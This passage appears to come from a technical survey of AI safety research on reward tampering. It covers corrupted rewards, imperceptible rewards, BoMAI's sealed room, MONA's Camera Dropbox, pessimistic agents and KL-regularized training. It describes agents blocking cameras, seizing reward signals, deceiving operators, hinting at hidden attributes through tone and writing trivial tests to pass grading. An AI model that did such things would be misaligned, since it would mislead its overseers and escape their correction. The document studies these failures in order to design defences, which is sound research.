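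Their first theorem shows that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both in the shower and in the kitchen. In one possible world, only the shower's reward is false, and its true value is 0. In another, only the kitchen's is false, and its true value is 0. If the robot spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, it loses an average of $f$ per cycle in the first world and $1-f$ in the second. One of these losses is always at least ½, which is half the worst possible loss of 1.

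The usual agents can fail even under assumptions that should make the task easier. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent reach every state and stay there, and make states with high true reward common. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still have nearly the worst possible regret, and so can one that maximizes true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. With 25 states, the regret can reach 0.96 per cycle on a scale from 0 to 1. The second agent settles on the state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and in some worlds that state is corrupt.

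This result doesn't contradict the theorem about value reinforcement learning, which removes the agent's motive to create false evidence. That approach assumes the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, and the shower breaks this assumption.

Everitt and colleagues also ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, in a grid with several tiles that had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile. The corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The agent spent nearly all its time there and averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009.

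An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing can contradict a false reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about states it is not currently in. Suppose the robot can ask from three places about the reward for standing in the shower, and knows that at most one of those places gives corrupt answers.

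| Where the robot asks | Reported value of standing in the shower |
|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 |
| Hall | 0 |
| Shower | 1 |

If the true value were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, so it must be 0. In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true value from observations of it made in more than $2q$ states. Observing it from a single state known to be safe, such as the designers' lab, is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these conditions, and the agent can always reach any state from any other, the average regret of an agent that seeks true reward goes to zero.

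Some sources of feedback meet these conditions better than others. Human evaluations given in the lab can cover any situation, and stories told almost anywhere can describe other states. An agent that infers values by watching a person act learns mainly about states the person could soon reach, so it may have too few other states from which to check a given state's value.

A person in the lab could explain to the cleaning robot that a dirty room is just as bad when a photograph covers the camera. This helps only if the robot is designed to maximize the true reward. A robot that maximizes the incoming signal could learn that the photograph is worthless to its owner and still put it up. The proof also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the feedback describes. If the person in the lab is wrong about what makes a room clean, the robot will get the same wrong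 answer wherever it asks.

### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

When the goal is not the incoming signal, the agent may never perceive its true reward. People often pursue such goals. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa and usually doesn't see the result.

Kosoy distinguishes rewards that the agent doesn't perceive at the time, but could estimate with an experiment, from rewards that no experiment could give it information about. The second kind can make learning impossible even in a world without traps. Suppose one of two switches lights a lamp in a sealed room, the reward is 1 in each cycle the lamp is lit, and the agent observes the same thing whichever switch it presses. If the agent initially thinks each switch is equally likely to work the lamp, its expected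 reward will always be ½ per cycle, while an agent that knew the wiring would get 1.

Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it doesn't change the expected utility of any policy, but it hides the agent's failure to learn. Both switches now have an estimated reward of ½, so the agent appears to lose nothing by its ignorance.

Kosoy's solution is to let rewards differ only between situations that the agent could tell apart. A state of the world is defined by how likely each observation would be after any sequence of actions. Situations with the same probabilities count as one state, so they have the same reward. The reward of a lottery between states must be the probability-weighted average of their rewards, and the reward function must be continuous. Kosoy proves that for every such function, some experiment gives an estimate of the present reward that is correct on average.

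The experiment may set back the agent's goal. In Kosoy's example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips works levers on a closed box to bend scrap metal inside it. It can open a shutter to look, but this sends the machinery into chaos and ruins the paperclips. It therefore has to look sometimes to learn which levers work, and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time. Kosoy proves a bound on the regret of an agent that alternates between acting on its current beliefs and running such experiments. The proof assumes that the world has no traps, that experiments finish within a bounded time on average, and that the agent sees a label for each state, although it may not know what the label means.

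Under this definition, if a removable photograph covers the cleaning robot's lens, a clean floor and a dirty one are still different states, because the robot could uncover the lens and look. If the robot permanently destroys all its sensors, the two become the same state and must have the same reward. The designers can make that reward low, but they can't make it depend on whether the floor is clean. Kosoy notes a similar limit for death. If all observations after death are the same, a bodyguard robot can't value what happens to its client after the robot is destroyed.

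Work on monitored Markov decision processes studies a simpler version, in which the agent can see the state but a separate monitor determines whether it sees the reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a button turns the monitor on, and the agent receives a penalty while the monitor is on. The agent first has to press the button to find out where the reward is. Once it knows, its best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with the monitor off and collect the reward without seeing it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if the rewards are never visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a weaker, worst-case standard of success for problems where some rewards are never visible.

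### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Score futures with the present reward function | the reward function and the reward signal, but not the camera | the function affects the world only through the agent's actions |
| Define utility on the inferred state | the camera and the reward signal; the utility function needs the first remedy too | designers can find the right quantities in a learned model, even as the model changes |
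| Treat reward as evidence and constrain actions | the evidence about the goal, wherever in the chain the agent might falsify it | the two forecasts agree when nothing has tampered with the reward, and utility functions that favor tampering have little weight |
| Use the reward function people would have given under a safe policy | the process by which people correct the reward function | the agent can predict what would have happened under that policy |
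| Give feedback about other states | the agent's knowledge of the true reward when some readings are false | the agent seeks true reward, and has a safe place or enough honest places from which to check |
| Reward only differences the agent could detect | the possibility of learning a reward the agent doesn't perceive | experiments end within a limited time on average, and the world has no traps |

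## Limiting how far ahead and how boldly the agent acts

Designers can leave reward as the agent's goal but weaken its reason to seize the reward channel. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes has little reason to build defenses around the camera its reward depends on, and an agent that expects the worst from anything new may not try to. Designers can also penalize an agent for departing from human behavior.

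### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a variant of AIXI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In each cycle it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The cycles are grouped into episodes of fixed length, and BoMAI chooses every action to maximize the reward of the current episode only.

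No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining cycle. Suppose an episode has 100 cycles and the agent earns 0.6 in each. If it persuaded the operator to leave after 40 cycles, it would lose the 36 points it could have earned in the other 60. Nothing the operator then did outside could raise that episode's reward, and the agent gives no weight to later episodes.

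The agent still has to learn about its world, and exploring can lead it into traps. Cohen and colleagues add that random exploration, which sometimes works in stationary environments, fails in general ones. A human mentor, who is not the operator, therefore explores on the agent's behalf. Before each episode, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and about the mentor's policy if the mentor takes over. The mentor then controls the whole episode with probability

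$$p = \min(1,\ \eta\cdot \text{expected information gain}),$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. When $p$ is below 1, an exploratory episode yields $p/\eta$ units of information on average and happens with probability $p$, so each episode contributes at least $p^2/\eta$. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the sum of $p^2$ over all episodes must be finite, and $p$ goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, to within any margin, if it gives positive prior probability to the true environment and to the mentor's real policy.

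### Rewards stored in memory

The argument about the door assumes that nothing can change a reward once the episode is over. But the reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and the agent might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later overwrites this number with a 1. As with the box and the camera, the agent can't tell from ordinary use whether the typed reward or the stored one counts.

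BoMAI's prior favors the typed reward by penalizing memory use. Each hypothesis is a program that has unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to $\lambda^\ell$ for some $\lambda$ below 1. A program that predicts the typed reward has to simulate only the room during the episode, and can simulate the rest of the world between episodes. A program in which the reward depends on what the operator does later has to compute those later events before the episode ends. If this takes 20 extra cells and $\lambda$ is ½, the second program gets about a millionth of the first one's prior weight.

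The theorem assumes that if a hypothesis is accurate enough and lets the agent's actions affect the current reward through the outside world, it must use more memory than the true environment. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI probably becomes unambitious. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a hypothesis in which influencing the outside world can't raise its reward.

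To test the assumption, they looked at successful agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks and found that agents for larger environments used more memory. This is only weak support, because the assumption is about programs that predict the same room almost equally well, and the leaderboard agents were built for different tasks.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens in earlier episodes. A commenter on Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which presented an earlier version of the design, argued that eventual safety is easy to get. Whenever the agent acts on a false belief about tampering, its prediction fails and the belief loses weight, so even an agent without the special prior would stop trying after a finite number of attempts. Cohen replied that the design was meant to reach safety without requiring dangerous attempts. Cohen and colleagues also expect,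 based on intuition rather than proof, that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the operator inside the room. Another commenter imagined asking it whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent will answer no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the reward would stop. Cohen conceded that the operator can only reward answers that sound plausible. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of failure safe to correct by trial and error, because an agent with no goals outside the room can be wrong or deceptive without causing a catastrophe.

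### Short horizons in practice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained agents with an even shorter horizon, using a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

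They tested this in a grid game called Camera Dropbox. A camera monitors a hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box, but it can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, they earn 0.9 and 1.7 points. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned the trick. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and the simulated overseer didn't rate it as useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) calls the game a transparent version of sensor tampering. The game makes the incentive easy to see, but it can't show how often a real system would discover such a trick.

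In another experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the experimenters graded with those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but produced a model whose code scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate, more thorough set.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that had to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. When approval depended on how well a frozen model decided from the summary, the model writing the summary learned to hint at the nationality through its tone.

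MONA removes the motive only for tricks that take more than one step, and holding a card in front of a camera might take just one. The agent also keeps an incentive to mislead the overseer. It would probably miss excellent strategies that make no sense to people, such as the move that baffled experts when the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proposed MONA only for systems much more capable than those of early 2025.

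### Planning for the worst plausible case

A long horizon is less dangerous if the agent distrusts plans that depend on one hypothesis being right. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. From this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, it judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst:

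$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. In one, reward follows the task, and in the other, it follows the signal.

| Plan | Value if reward follows the task (weight 0.4) | Value if reward follows the signal (weight 0.6) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take control of the signal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |

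AIXI acts on the average over the hypotheses, so it takes control of the signal. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent keeps both hypotheses and does the task. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the signal hypothesis alone has enough weight to fill the set, so the pessimistic agent also takes control of the signal. The same would happen at $\beta = 0.95$ if some accident, such as glare on the camera, pushed the weight of the signal hypothesis above 95%.

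The general guarantee therefore uses a different kind of hypothesis. For any event $E$, such as the agent covering the camera, there is a possible world that is exactly like the real one until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. Until $E$ happens, experience can't change the odds between this world and the real one. If $\beta$ is high enough to include this world, an action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another action, and if all its options have a worst-case value of 0, it hands the decision to a mentor.

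Cohen and Hutter prove that with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w_\mu},$$

the agent will never be the one to cause $E$ for the first time. Here $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the weight of the world with the zero rewards relative to it. If the mentor never causes $E$ either, it never happens. The designers don't need to describe $E$ or even think of it, though a program must be able to recognize it within set limits on time and memory.

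The required pessimism can be extreme. If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, $c_E$ is about one in a million. With $w_\mu = 0.01$, a 99% guarantee then requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-10}$. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the true environment would gain weight before the agent took over.

### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic agent doesn't explore on its own. If a mentor never pulls the better of two levers, the agent may never pull it either, since in some plausible world that lever gives no reward. The agent learns about new options mainly by deferring to the mentor. At each step, it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, calculates the reward the mentor would get, and defers if that exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. If the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's is 0.6, and the random amount is uniform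 between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If heads earns 1 point, tails earns half a point, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

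Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an agent that maximizes an ordinary average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, for some large $L$. A plan with probability $p$ of leading to $-L$ forever is worth at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L = 999$, an agent that can safely earn 0.6 per cycle by doing its task will refuse to seize control of its reward signal if it sees more than a 0.04% chance of this leading to $-L$ forever. Whenever the best value the agent expects falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times to explore, but they do so less and less often.

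If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of a program that recognizes $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, this one holds with certainty and doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that over $T$ steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best of several mentors grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

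The two guarantees are hard to get together. An event that takes 20 bits to recognize requires an $L$ of at least a million. The limit on the agent's total squared shortfall includes the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, but the shortfall can never exceed 1 per step, so the total can never exceed $T$. With $L$ at a million, the limit therefore adds no information until $T$ passes roughly $10^{38}$ steps. The agent may well learn faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

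The handcuffs also block good events that no mentor has ever caused, such as a feat beyond human ability. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop the successor.

### Staying close to human behavior

Developers of language models already use a simpler safeguard. They train a model to imitate human text, then train it further with rewards while limiting how far its policy $\pi$ can move from the imitator $\pi_0$. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

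$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $a$ stands for a whole sequence of actions. If the imitator gives some behavior a probability of 1/1000, always behaving that way costs $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 units, called nats. If the imitator gives it probability zero, the cost is infinite.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. A person might never seize a reward channel, but an imitator trained on a limited amount of that person's behavior still assigns some small probability to it, especially in a new situation. Training for reward can then make the agent more likely to do it.

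Their proof assumes a Bayesian imitator with Solomonoff's prior. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, another makes the same predictions until some new event $E$, then predicts that the person will pursue nearly maximal reward. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the imitator must give such hypotheses at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief, however much of the person's behavior it has seen before $E$. After $E$, the agent can therefore pursue nearly maximal reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays at or below $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats. With $\Delta = 30$, the limit is about 21 nats for the rest of the agent's life.

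$\Delta$ is small if $E$ is simple, because a rule for adding up rewards is short. But $\Delta$ also includes the length of a number that depends on the agent's history and target value, and this may be longer. More human data hardly helps, because although it makes some simple events familiar, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

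To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation was 256 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget for each one.

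With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student was silent too. The teacher used most of its budget at the start, because once the conversation was silent, the imitator gave more silence a high probability. With 10 nats, this happened only part of the time. A budget of 10 nats should allow only behavior to which the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 or more, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original imitator's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Making the conversations longer on the same budget did not make silence rarer.

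The experiment confirms that a reward-trained model can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behavior unlike a human's. It doesn't test whether such a model would go on to seize a reward channel, since the teacher only exploited a poor measure of the student's mood.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns to it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help 20% of the time. If any plausible hypothesis gives an action probability zero, so does the imitator. As long as one of those hypotheses is true of the person, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. The imitator needs less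 help over time. Nobody knows how to approximate it at the scale of a modern language model.

Pessimism about the reward itself is easier to try. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares language models trained on an ordinary learned reward with models trained on a pessimistic one. A KL penalty helped training a lot with the ordinary reward but hurt it with the pessimistic one, which suggests that the pessimistic reward left less to exploit. The models could not tamper with their reward channel, so the result concerns errors in the reward and not control over it.
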